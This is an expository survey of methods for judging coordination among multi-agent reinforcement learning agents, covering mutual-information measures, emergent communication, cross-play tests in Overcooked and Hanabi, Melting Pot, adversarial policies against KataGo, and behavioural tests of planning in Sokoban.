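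The measure of linked moves that failed in the predator study is a form of mutual information, which many studies of teamwork use. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and the sum runs over all combinations. Suppose two robots each turn left half the time and right half the time. If they always turn the same way, only two combinations occur, each with probability ½. Each contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½, so the total is 1 bit, the most possible with two choices. If they turn independently, the fraction is 1 for every combination, so its logarithm and the total are both 0.

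The robots' actions share 1 bit of mutual information whether they are following each other or obeying the same traffic light. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) uses mutual information between agents' actions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to indicate whether a reward scheme produces "emergent coordination" or independent strategies. The calculation leaves out what the agents see, so the robots at the traffic light would get the maximum score of 1. However, the framework chooses between reward schemes by their results on the real task and uses this score only as a guide.

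Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, deliberately built an extreme case. They divided twelve agents into three groups and trained each agent separately to imitate its group's fixed rule. The agents never exchanged messages or shared parameters, and no agent's actions affected another's training. Given the same input, members of a group chose the same action 98.4% of the time. Two standard clustering methods, applied to the agents' behaviour, recovered the three groups perfectly. A monitor watching for teams would have mistakenly reported three.

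Berg and colleagues propose looking for teams in the mutual information between the agents' internal states instead. When every agent received its own random input, this method found no groups. When all the agents received the same input, the false groups came back. This clearly shows that shared input can make agents look like a team, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed method. Agents with no contact and unrelated inputs are bound to have unrelated internal states, so the method could hardly have found groups among them. In the experiments where it did find real groups, the members of each group received the same target as part of their input, so shared input may explain that success as well.

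Low mutual information between agents' actions does not prove that they work separately. If one agent always holds down a pressure plate and the other always carries the object, neither one's action varies, so the mutual information is zero even though they divide the work perfectly. In a related example, Papadopoulos and Psannis measured how much an agent's observations revealed about its actions when it followed a fixed tit-for-tat rule, responding to what the rest of the group had done (*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The rule was the same in every run, but the result ranged from 0.004 bits to 1 bit depending on how much the others' behaviour varied, because the agent's responses vary little when the others' behaviour does.

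Papadopoulos and Psannis also found that the usual correction for chance, which shuffles the time order of one agent's record and measures again, fails while agents are still learning. Two agents that both gradually switch from turning left to turning right will have matching records even if they have never interacted. Shuffling destroys the trend that made the records match, so the match looks better than chance. Atif and Atif therefore switched learning off before measuring anything.

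A more careful measure counts only the link that remains after accounting for what each agent can see. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, applied two such measures, along with several others, to standard learning methods in 37 cooperative scenarios. One is the mutual information between two agents' simultaneous actions, given both agents' current observations. The robots at the traffic light would score zero on it, as long as both can see the light. The other measures, over the whole episode, how much one agent's past helps predict a second agent's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past reveals.

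Tessera and colleagues found that coordination was common, but it was often simultaneous coupling, which they call brittle, with agents having little influence on each other over time. Two agents that have each settled on a landmark to visit would show this pattern without reacting to each other. Agents without memory also did as well as agents with memory in more than half of the scenarios. Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore seldom evidence that agents have worked out what their partners know or intend.

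In at least one clear case, the measure of influence over time tracks what it is meant to measure. In a game called Speaker–Listener, one agent sees the goal but can't move, and has to guide the other through a narrow message channel. This game had the highest value of the three that Tessera and colleagues examined closely. The value was low in another game, where both agents' observations and messages made the goals available at every step.

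Even so, the measure detects whether one agent's past helps predict another's actions, which can happen without any influence. Suppose one predator sees a prey at step 9, and its partner sees the same prey at step 10 and turns towards it. The first predator's past helps predict that turn because the calculation leaves out what the partner sees at step 10. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change what one agent does and see whether the other's behaviour changes.

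### Messages that nobody uses

Researchers have made this kind of experiment most precise in studies of communication. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signalling*, in which an agent's messages relate to what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, in which messages change what the receiver does. They showed that agents can learn to signal even when their messages don't change what the receiver does.

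Two agents whose interests only partly overlapped played a series of simple games. In each round, both saw a new random table of payoffs, exchanged messages without penalty, and then chose an action. After training, an agent's messages carried some information about its next action. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.202, well above what random messages would give. Plots of the learned policies seemed to show one agent clearly announcing its next move.

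Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents, replacing each message with a random symbol before the other agent received it. The messages sent could therefore have no effect, yet the figure was 0.198. The researchers also swapped each of the original agents' messages for every possible alternative. The receiver's choice hardly changed in 89% of the smallest games and in nearly all of the larger ones.

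The signals were a by-product of the network's design. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. To choose good actions, an agent needed those layers to separate situations that called for different actions, and its messages came to reflect the same separation. The figure was still 0.171 when the message output received no training. It fell to 0.028 when the agents had separate networks for acting and messaging.

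The messages gave the receivers little useful information. Lowe and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict an opponent's action and found that including the message barely improved the predictions, because the payoff table already contained the relevant information. They don't claim that this failure is common, but it could occur wherever actions and messages share layers, as they do in many systems. Most of the measures in use at the time detected only signalling. The 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* repeats the warning that a receiver may ignore a message however informative it is.

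Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on a test that cuts off the messages after training and checks whether the score falls. Neural networks can fail on any unfamiliar input, including a blank where there used to be a message, so the score might fall even if the messages meant nothing. Swapping one ordinary message for another avoids this problem.

Averaging over games can also hide an agent's use of its partner's messages. Suppose that one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other always makes the best reply. If the payoffs change at random, the best reply to "left" will be left in half of the games and right in the other half. On average, the message seems to have no effect, even though the receiver relies on it every time. The experimenter therefore has to measure the effect of changing the message while the payoffs stay fixed, and only then average over games. The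 same precaution applies to agents that coordinate by watching each other's movements, because a useful response will nearly always depend on the situation.

### Looking at the work as well as the score

Many studies still infer coordination from success. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained groups of agents to reach a single goal on a grid and defined cooperative success as the share of episodes in which every agent reached it. Success was high on small, sparsely populated grids and collapsed as the number of agents grew. Yamaguchi describes this as a shift from a coordinated phase to a disordered one.

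But requiring every agent to arrive makes success harder for larger groups even if the agents don't affect each other. Suppose each agent reaches the goal 90% of the time, regardless of the others. Two agents both arrive in 81% of episodes, and 32 agents all arrive in about 3%. These are the numbers of agents at Yamaguchi's lowest and highest densities on the eight-by-eight grid. Crowding and unstable learning probably lowered the success rate further, and Yamaguchi presents separate evidence of unstable learning. The success rate can't show how much of the collapse is due to poor coordination, and it is highest where the agents least need to coordinate.

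*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) proposes reporting measures of how agents work together alongside the score. The four kinds of measure cover how much agents interfere with each other or duplicate work, whether they complete the tasks that need joint effort, how they divide the work, and how much time and effort they waste. In the paper's main test environment, agents choose from tasks spread over a map. If several pick the same task, the closest agent gets it and the others lose a turn.

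Cardei and colleagues made 276 comparisons between pairs of learning methods. In 121 of them, the average scores were within 1% of each other, but in 38 of those 121, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns to clashes as the other's. The 38 comparisons are not independent, since a single clash-prone method can appear in several of them. Still, they show that two teams with nearly the same score may work together quite differently.

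One possible explanation is that the reward never penalised clashes. Cardei and colleagues tested this by retraining three of the methods with a penalty. Clashes fell by 22%, 12% and 4%, while the score on the original task changed by less than 0.4%. They take this as evidence that the score misses real changes in coordination. It could equally mean that clashes do little harm in this environment, so avoiding them doesn't make a team perform better. Clashes would matter more if losing a turn had serious consequences, for example if two delivery robots blocked an aisle.

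A process measure can also mislead when used alone. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, the rate of movements cancelled because robots got in each other's way was only 0.16% with one learning method and 2.3% with another. But the robots trained with the first method delivered only 0.12 shelves per episode, while those trained with the second delivered 2.7. Cardei and colleagues conclude that robots may interfere little with each other just because they are doing little work. Their measures also don't show whether the busier robots help each other. Replacing one of the four with a robot that moves at random, as in the predator study, would give a first estimate of how much the other three depend on the robot that was replaced.

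## Unfamiliar partners and opponents

Replacing a robot's teammate with one that moves at random, as in the predator study, shows how much the team depends on that teammate, but not whether the robot could work with a different, equally skilled teammate. To test this, researchers pair agents that trained separately, or pair agents with people. Scores often collapse, though not always for the same reason.

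### Two perfect teams that fail together

Suppose two delivery robots have to meet at one of two doors to hand over a parcel. The doors are equally close, and the robots can't exchange messages. The team earns 1 point if both choose the same door and nothing otherwise.

| | Robot 2 goes east | Robot 2 goes west |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes east | 1 | 0 |
| Robot 1 goes west | 0 | 1 |

One laboratory trains a pair of robots by self-play, and early in training both happen to choose the east door slightly more often. Going east then earns a higher average reward, so training reinforces it until both robots always go east. In another laboratory, the robots happen to choose the west door more often early on, and they end up always going west. Each pair scores a perfect 1, but a robot from the first laboratory will always score 0 with a robot from the second.

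Going east is a private convention. The choice is arbitrary and works only because the partner makes the same one, and an outsider couldn't predict it from the task. Self-play can't expose the convention because an agent's copy shares all its conventions.

Cross-play, which tests separately trained agents together, can. For two pairs A and B, the cross-play score is

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

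where J is the average return and A₁ is the member of pair A that plays the first role. If many laboratories trained robots for the parcel task and half the pairs settled on each door, the average self-play score would be 1 and the average cross-play score about 0.5. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe a large gap between the two averages as a sign that agents rely too much on arbitrary conventions. It can also have a duller cause, which took researchers several years to separate out.

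### Cooking with people

In the video game Overcooked, players prepare dishes together in a shared kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. It has five small kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a loop and collide if they choose opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can reach everything, so they have to pass things to each other.

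The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of agents. They also recorded people playing together and trained networks to imitate them. A third kind of agent trained with one of these networks as its partner. The researchers then tested all three kinds of agents with another network, which had been trained on separate recordings.

The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the imitation human. The imitation's clumsiness explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained with that exact partner did much better.

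Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with an imitation human scored higher than both other kinds in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, which the imitation human couldn't do.

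Agents sometimes kept those habits even when a human partner acted differently. In Coordination Ring, agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot. They stood waiting for someone to serve soup from it while their human partner filled the bottom one.

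The collisions look like a clash of conventions. The waiting might be one too, but perhaps the agent had never seen onions in the bottom pot and didn't know what to do. Carroll and colleagues considered whether training with an imitation human helps only because its erratic play exposes the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a single agent on many kinds of kitchens and seeing whether self-play then worked better.

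### Hanabi and Other-Play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to build five stacks, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends when players have played three wrong cards.

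Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents with a leading method called SAD. They used SAD alone, with an extra task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable, with their new training method, Other-Play, and with both additions. For each of these four combinations, they trained twelve agents with different seeds and network designs and had every pair play 10,000 games.

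| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + extra task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, so they don't predict the differences in cross-play. The SAD agents had learned different codes. A hint about a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to its new partner.

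Other-Play prevents many such codes by relabelling the game during training. In the parcel task, the program would swap the two doors for one robot in half of the episodes, so that its "east" becomes west. A pair that always goes "east" then meets only half the time, and no other rule for choosing between the doors does better. The task could also include a front desk, which is further away and earns the team 0.8 if both robots go there. Robots trained by ordinary self-play would still go to a door, because meeting there earns 1. Under Other-Play, the doors are worth 0.5 on average and the desk is still worth 0.8, since swapping the doors doesn't move it, so robots from different laboratories will all learn to go to the desk.

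In general, Other-Play looks for the policy that maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and E is the average over all such relabellings. In Hanabi, each player gets its own random shuffle of the colours in every episode. A code in which blue means "play" no longer works, because the partner may see that colour as red.

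Some codes survive the shuffling of colours. For example, one agent trained with Other-Play used a hint about *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play also requires the designers to know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes Hanabi agents that discover suitable relabellings themselves, by looking for ones that preserve the expected return of the best self-play policies. Agents trained with only 11 of these relabellings, instead of the 120 possible colour shuffles, still worked well in cross-play.

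Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club to each play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. A third wrong card ended 45% of the games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of those with the self-play agent. Twenty games per agent is a small sample, but both agents played the same 20 decks, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of them and worse on three.

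The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Based on that score, it should have been a good partner. Agents that share code and settings can evidently arrive at similar conventions, so cross-play between seeds may not involve truly unfamiliar partners.

Wolski and colleagues tested this for Other-Play by training agents in a cooperative game called Yokai, using 22 versions of the code and eight seeds for each. Eleven versions produced agents that played well enough to compare. These agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Testing across seeds therefore seems to be a fair substitute for testing across versions of Other-Play, at least in this game. It may not be for ordinary self-play, which does nothing to discourage arbitrary conventions.

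Human partners are a harder test, but experiments with people are expensive and difficult to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) created standard test partners by training imitation players on a large set of human Hanabi games. They released only 3,079 of the games and keep the imitation players on their own server so that nobody can train against them.

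Language models often fail to choose the front desk, even though the choice seems easy for anyone who can reason about the problem. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal. Gemini 3 Pro treated "cat" as the natural meaning of "light on", while GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning. Mixed pairs scored well below the 5 points that removing the wall guarantees. Newer models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. When both players received the same short text of general coordination principles, they consistently chose the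 safe option.

### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Agents can get low cross-play scores even when their conventions don't clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with another guessing game, in which the first player presses one of several buttons and a numbered bulb lights up. Whichever button the player chooses, an odd number means one animal and an even number means the other, so the second player could always guess correctly without any prior agreement. But agents trained by self-play had seen only the bulbs that went with their own partner's favourite button, so they failed with new partners.

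To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked was of this kind, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play in each kitchen. They then trained another ten whose episodes started from situations that arose when different agents played together. These agents still practised only with copies of themselves. Two kitchens had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play to begin with. The scores in the others were as follows.

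| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with new partners in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar situations. Their conclusion is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap nearly disappeared. In Coordination Ring, 60% of the gap remained, as we would expect if agents still disagreed about which way to walk. The extra starting situations also came from episodes played by the same ten agents later used as test partners, so these partners weren't complete strangers. Even so, unfamiliar situations turned out to matter a great deal, although Carroll and colleagues had thought this rival explanation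 unlikely.

OvercookedV2 is a new version of the game in which conventions matter more. Agents see only part of the kitchen, and sometimes only one cook can see the recipe. Self-play agents invented signals for the recipe, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. In one small kitchen, the informed cook can instead give up points to press a button that displays the recipe. In that kitchen, self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with new ones. Varied starts raised the score with new partners only to −17, and Other-Play raised it to 4. The best result, 46, came from Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier checkpoints.

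Two other kitchens have no such button, and the cooks find out only whether each delivery was correct. Unfamiliar partners would have to try out signals and agree on their meaning during the episode. No method came close. The highest average cross-play score in either kitchen was 23, while self-play agents scored 194 with their own partners in the larger one.

### Many kitchens and many partners

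Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran a test much like the one Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens and trained agents by self-play in kitchens it generated, leaving out the five original ones. In those five kitchens, the agents did better in cross-play than agents that had trained there. In 100 other new kitchens, agents trained by two methods that used more varied partners but only a single kitchen scored zero.

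A rule such as "stay out of your partner's way" works in most kitchens and with most partners, unlike "walk to the third cell from the left", which stops working when the kitchen changes. When 80 people played with the agents, those agents trained on many kitchens had the fewest collisions and got better ratings than all the agents trained on a single kitchen. They also scored higher than ordinary self-play agents and those trained with Fictitious Co-Play, but lower than agents from the strongest single-kitchen method, which had trained in the test kitchens. Jha and colleagues suggest that giving way can lower the score if the human is following a poor strategy.

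Training in varied environments doesn't always prepare agents for new partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a task very similar to the parcel problem, in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Self-play agents that had trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, these agents earned about half as much as agents whose training had varied both.

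To vary both partners and environments, Zhang and colleagues trained several self-play agents across many environments and saved checkpoints from early, middle and late in their training. They then trained a new agent with all of these checkpoints as partners. It also had to predict what the environment would look like after the next step, which requires anticipating what the partner will do. In two Overcooked kitchens it had never seen, the new agent scored higher with 73 human players than agents trained with five earlier methods did. An agent trained without the prediction task did worse with unfamiliar agents.

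The agent also seems to adapt to its partner rather than follow a fixed routine. In one common situation in Coordination Ring, it usually put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained. With a poorly trained partner, it preferred a pot that needed just one more onion, so that at least one soup would get cooked.

### Strangers in a group

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) extends the test from pairs to groups of up to 16 players. Each of Melting Pot's more than 80 test scenarios combines a *substrate* (the map, objects and rules) with a *background population* of other players. Agents can train in the substrate for any length of time, but they never encounter the background players before the test. The score is the average reward of the agents being tested.

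There are three modes:

- In *resident* mode, the tested agents are in the majority. This shows whether their way of cooperating survives the arrival of a few outsiders.
- In *visitor* mode, they are in the minority and may have to fit in with the habits of the background players.
- In *universalization* mode, there are no background players, and every player is a copy of the same policy.

The Clean Up substrate shows why all three modes are useful. Players earn rewards by harvesting berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. A policy that only harvests could do very well as a visitor among players that keep the river clean, but if everyone followed it, the berries would run out. Universalization mode would reveal this problem, although it doesn't test how agents treat strangers. Melting Pot can also record the background players' rewards to check whether the tested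 agents did well at their expense.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with new social situations than agents trained to maximise their own. A team that worked well in training can still score badly, because the test draws each player independently from the trained population. A team of one specialist cleaner and one specialist harvester might therefore enter as two harvesters. Leibo and colleagues penalise fixed roles deliberately, because they want agents that can take on whichever role is needed. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the assumption that agents already know the substrate, which rules out an unfamiliar map as the cause of a failure. But new players can still put agents in unfamiliar situations, as they did in Overcooked.

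### Failures between familiar teammates

Teammates that trained together can also fail each other, but such failures may be rare and expensive to find. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one that comes from incompatible choices and not from one agent's lack of ability. Their method compares the agents' value estimates at the start of an episode:

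D(s) = Σ |max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ|

Here max Qᵢ is the return that agent i predicts for its best action in situation s, and the sum runs over all pairs of agents. Agents that share a reward should predict roughly the same return. If one predicts 100 and the other 20, at least one prediction is probably wrong. The method runs a test episode only when D is unusually large.

In a game where one agent has to guide another to a landmark, the method found failures in 23% of episodes (1,008 of 4,444), compared with 5% (1,250 of 25,000) for random testing. In a coin-collecting game with separately trained networks, it gave no significant improvement, because the starting position had little influence on the result.

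However, Gross and colleagues counted any episode with an unusually low reward as a failure, so some of these failures may have nothing to do with coordination. Agents can also disagree about the expected return just because they see different things, as the guide and its partner do. The method helps find bad episodes with little effort, but someone still has to look at each one to see what went wrong.

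### Human teams have conventions too

A team's cooperation can be real even if its members can't work with strangers. Human teams also depend on conventions, and Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured this dependence in *The Convention Gap*, using 425 online Hanabi games between people. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it was a mistake, given the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The players made mistakes 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted, so their partners' choices must have conveyed more than the literal content.

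Convention may not explain the whole gap, because a partner who simply tends to point out playable cards would also produce one. But these players came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, and many probably used them. A newcomer can read those conventions and join in, whereas nobody publishes a SAD agent's conventions, and the next training run will produce different ones.

I think the objection is right about Hanabi. Players can't see their own cards, so a pair can't average 24 out of 25 unless each player uses information from the other. The SAD agents' teamwork was real, and a cross-play score of 2.52 shows only that it worked with a very narrow range of partners. The objection is weaker for tasks that one agent could do alone, or where identical habits would produce the same result, as may have happened in XLand's two small games. There, success with separately trained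 partners would be much better evidence of teamwork.

People are also much better at repairing a mismatch. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, human players noticed that an agent kept to one route to the serving area, and within a single game they learned to stay out of its way. An agent that could do this in the OvercookedV2 kitchens without a button would have a more general kind of teamwork than one that has only perfected a code with a copy of itself.

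### Opponents that look for a weakness

Unfamiliar opponents should be less of a problem than unfamiliar partners because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a partner's unexpected mistake hurts the team, while an opponent's only helps the agent. This reasoning assumes that the agent plays well enough to take advantage of the mistake, and even the strongest Go programs sometimes don't.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring, because KataGo misjudges how vulnerable the ring is. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though novices can easily learn to defend against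 the trick. A Go expert among the researchers who discovered the trick learned to use it without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo is still skilled, since it beats practically everyone who doesn't know the trick. But the failure shows that KataGo hasn't learned the general rule a human would learn for judging which stones are safe, even though its judgement worked in millions of games. It also shows that KataGo is superhuman only against ordinary opponents, and that an average score against them is a poor guide to results against someone searching for a weakness.

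Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training, after which it never lost to the original adversary. With further training, the adversary won 92% of games using only a slight variation of its old strategy. The researchers then alternated between training the program and training the adversary for nine rounds. The final program beat nearly all the earlier adversaries when it searched enough moves ahead, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much computation won 81% of games against it. They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but the new program was vulnerable to the same strategy.

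The defences made attacks harder, particularly when the program had more time to search. But the program seemed to learn each variation of the ring separately, although the differences hardly matter to a human player. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from self-play, because a program that only plays opponents with its own blind spots is unlikely to discover them.

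## Planning judged from behaviour

Decision-time planning means choosing an action by forming possible future action sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences. KataGo does this by design, searching through possible continuations before each move. Model-free agents have no component for planning, yet some also seem to look ahead. An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour has to infer planning from its choices, and good choices over many steps are weak evidence, because training can teach an agent which actions work well without it having to predict their consequences when it acts.

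Suppose an agent earns the most by walking past a small reward to collect a large one ten steps further on. At first it reaches the large reward by chance, and Q-learning raises the estimate for the last step. Over later episodes, the higher estimate spreads back step by step to the one that passes the small reward. The trained agent looks patient because it walks past the small reward, but it does so only by comparing stored numbers for its current position, without considering where its path leads.

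A neural network can extend such stored responses to similar situations. In the early online discussion of XLand, one commentator gave the example of OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team video game Dota 2. It seemed to anticipate its opponents, but according to the commentator it had just met many similar situations in training and learned which actions worked. This is a plausible default explanation rather than a finding, because the same training could also have taught the network to predict its opponents.

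### Changing a distant consequence

Neuroscientists have the same problem with people and animals, and often test for planning with the two-step task. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes a version in which the player first chooses between two options. The first option leads to room 1 in 70% of trials and to room 2 in the other 30%, and the second does the reverse. Both rooms offer rewards whose probabilities drift slowly. Suppose the player chooses the first option, ends up in room 2 and wins there. A player with a simple habit will repeat the first option because it led to a win, whereas a planner will switch to the second because it leads to room 2 more often.

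*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports that a recurrent agent (one whose memory carries over between steps) behaved like the planner in a modified version of this task, although its training was model-free. This behaviour would count as planning by the usual standards of neuroscience. But *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) uses simulations to show that model-free strategies can sometimes "masquerade as being model-based". For example, an agent could remember which room last gave a reward and follow a stored rule to take the first option if it was room 1 and the second if it was room 2. It would then switch options at the right moments without predicting anything.

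*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that occasionally reverses which option usually leads to which room. The stored rule then fails, while a planner that has noticed the reversal can adjust. Scores on the original task wouldn't distinguish the two, because planning brings no higher reward there.

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a similar test for reinforcement learning. An agent learned to head for the better of two exits at opposite ends of its world, worth 4 and 2 points. The researchers then cut the better exit's reward to 1 and trained the agent only in the small area around that exit. When they put it back in the middle, where everything looked the same as before, an agent that planned with a learned model headed for the other exit at once. Two model-free agents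 needed more training first, and lost the equivalent of about 15,000 and 40,000 training steps.

Passing this test is stronger evidence that an agent plans than failing it is that the agent doesn't, because an agent can have a model and still use it badly. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two systems with learned world models, adapted poorly to such changes. Even on a simple grid, an agent with a suitable model failed because it updated its value estimates only for the places it was currently visiting.

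### Sokoban and the agent that plays it

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle becomes unsolvable. Other mistakes are harder to foresee, such as pushing a box onto the nearest target when the box will then block the way to another target.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for each box it took off a target and a small amount for every step.

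Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the puzzle, with a set of numbers for each square. Each layer updates every square by the same rule, using the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The main version runs its three layers three times before each move, for nine rounds of computation, and keeps its memory for the next move. Nobody gave the network the rules of Sokoban, a way to predict the next position or a search procedure.

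After a billion training steps, this agent solved 99% of the test levels. A large network without memory between moves solved 96%, and an agent built with an explicit component for simulating the future solved only 84%. So the score is weak evidence of whether an agent plans. The memoryless network can't carry a plan from one move to the next, although it might work out a new one each time.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects and looked for three signs of it: learning from few examples, coping with new kinds of situation, and making good use of extra time. They ask whether a network that copied a planner's choices almost perfectly should count as planning even if it doesn't look ahead explicitly. It probably should for someone who only wants puzzles solved, but such a network might never form a future action sequence, so it could plan by their definition without any decision-time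 planning.

### Fewer levels and more boxes

To test the first sign, Guez and colleagues trained the DRC and a smaller version, with one layer and one run per move, on only 10,000 levels. The DRC solved a share of new levels 6.5 percentage points lower than its share of training levels, while the smaller network's share fell by 33.5 points. Both networks replayed the same levels many times, so the result concerns how many different levels an agent needs rather than how much practice.

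The best explanation that doesn't involve planning is that the DRC learned better local rules, such as "never push a box into an empty corner". Its design makes such rules easy to reuse, because whatever it learns about one square applies to all the others. The DRC also generalised better than the smaller network when both learned by copying an expert's moves. This suggests that the design suits the puzzle, but it doesn't show what the network computes.

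Learning speed is a poor guide to whether an agent plans. When van Seijen and colleagues gave a planner a lot of irrelevant information and skipped the training around the changed exit, it learned about as slowly as a model-free agent without the extra information. The two differed only in how they responded to the distant change. An equivalent test in Sokoban would use two sets of new levels, one that local rules can solve and one in which a push that looks harmless locally proves fatal many moves later. Good local rules would work only on the first set.

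The second sign is that the DRC still performed well with more boxes than it was trained on. With seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the smaller network. The success rate of an earlier agent with an explicit simulation component had fallen by 34%, so even planners don't reliably handle extra boxes.

An agent could handle extra boxes one at a time, using the same rules for each. An experimenter could test for this by keeping the number of boxes fixed and varying how much they interfere with each other, for example by making the nearest box the wrong one to move first. The evidence is mixed. The best agents that Guez and colleagues trained solved 95% of medium-difficulty levels and 80% of hard ones, which would be surprising if they ignored how boxes interact. But in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke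 and colleagues, 2024), a DRC playing one fairly simple level tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

### Extra time before the first move

The third sign of planning is that the DRC did better with extra time to compute. Guez and colleagues blocked trained agents' actions for up to ten steps at the start of each level, so the picture stayed the same while the network kept computing. This raised the DRC's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, much as language models often do better if they write out their reasoning first. A network with an ordinary memory, not laid out like the puzzle, did not improve.

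*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) puts the improvement at 4.7% when the network receives the first observation ten times. The 2024 study reports the same figure for six extra steps, and a slight drop in success beyond 16. A search that kept the best plan found so far wouldn't get worse with more time, but a network might if its training never included waits that long.

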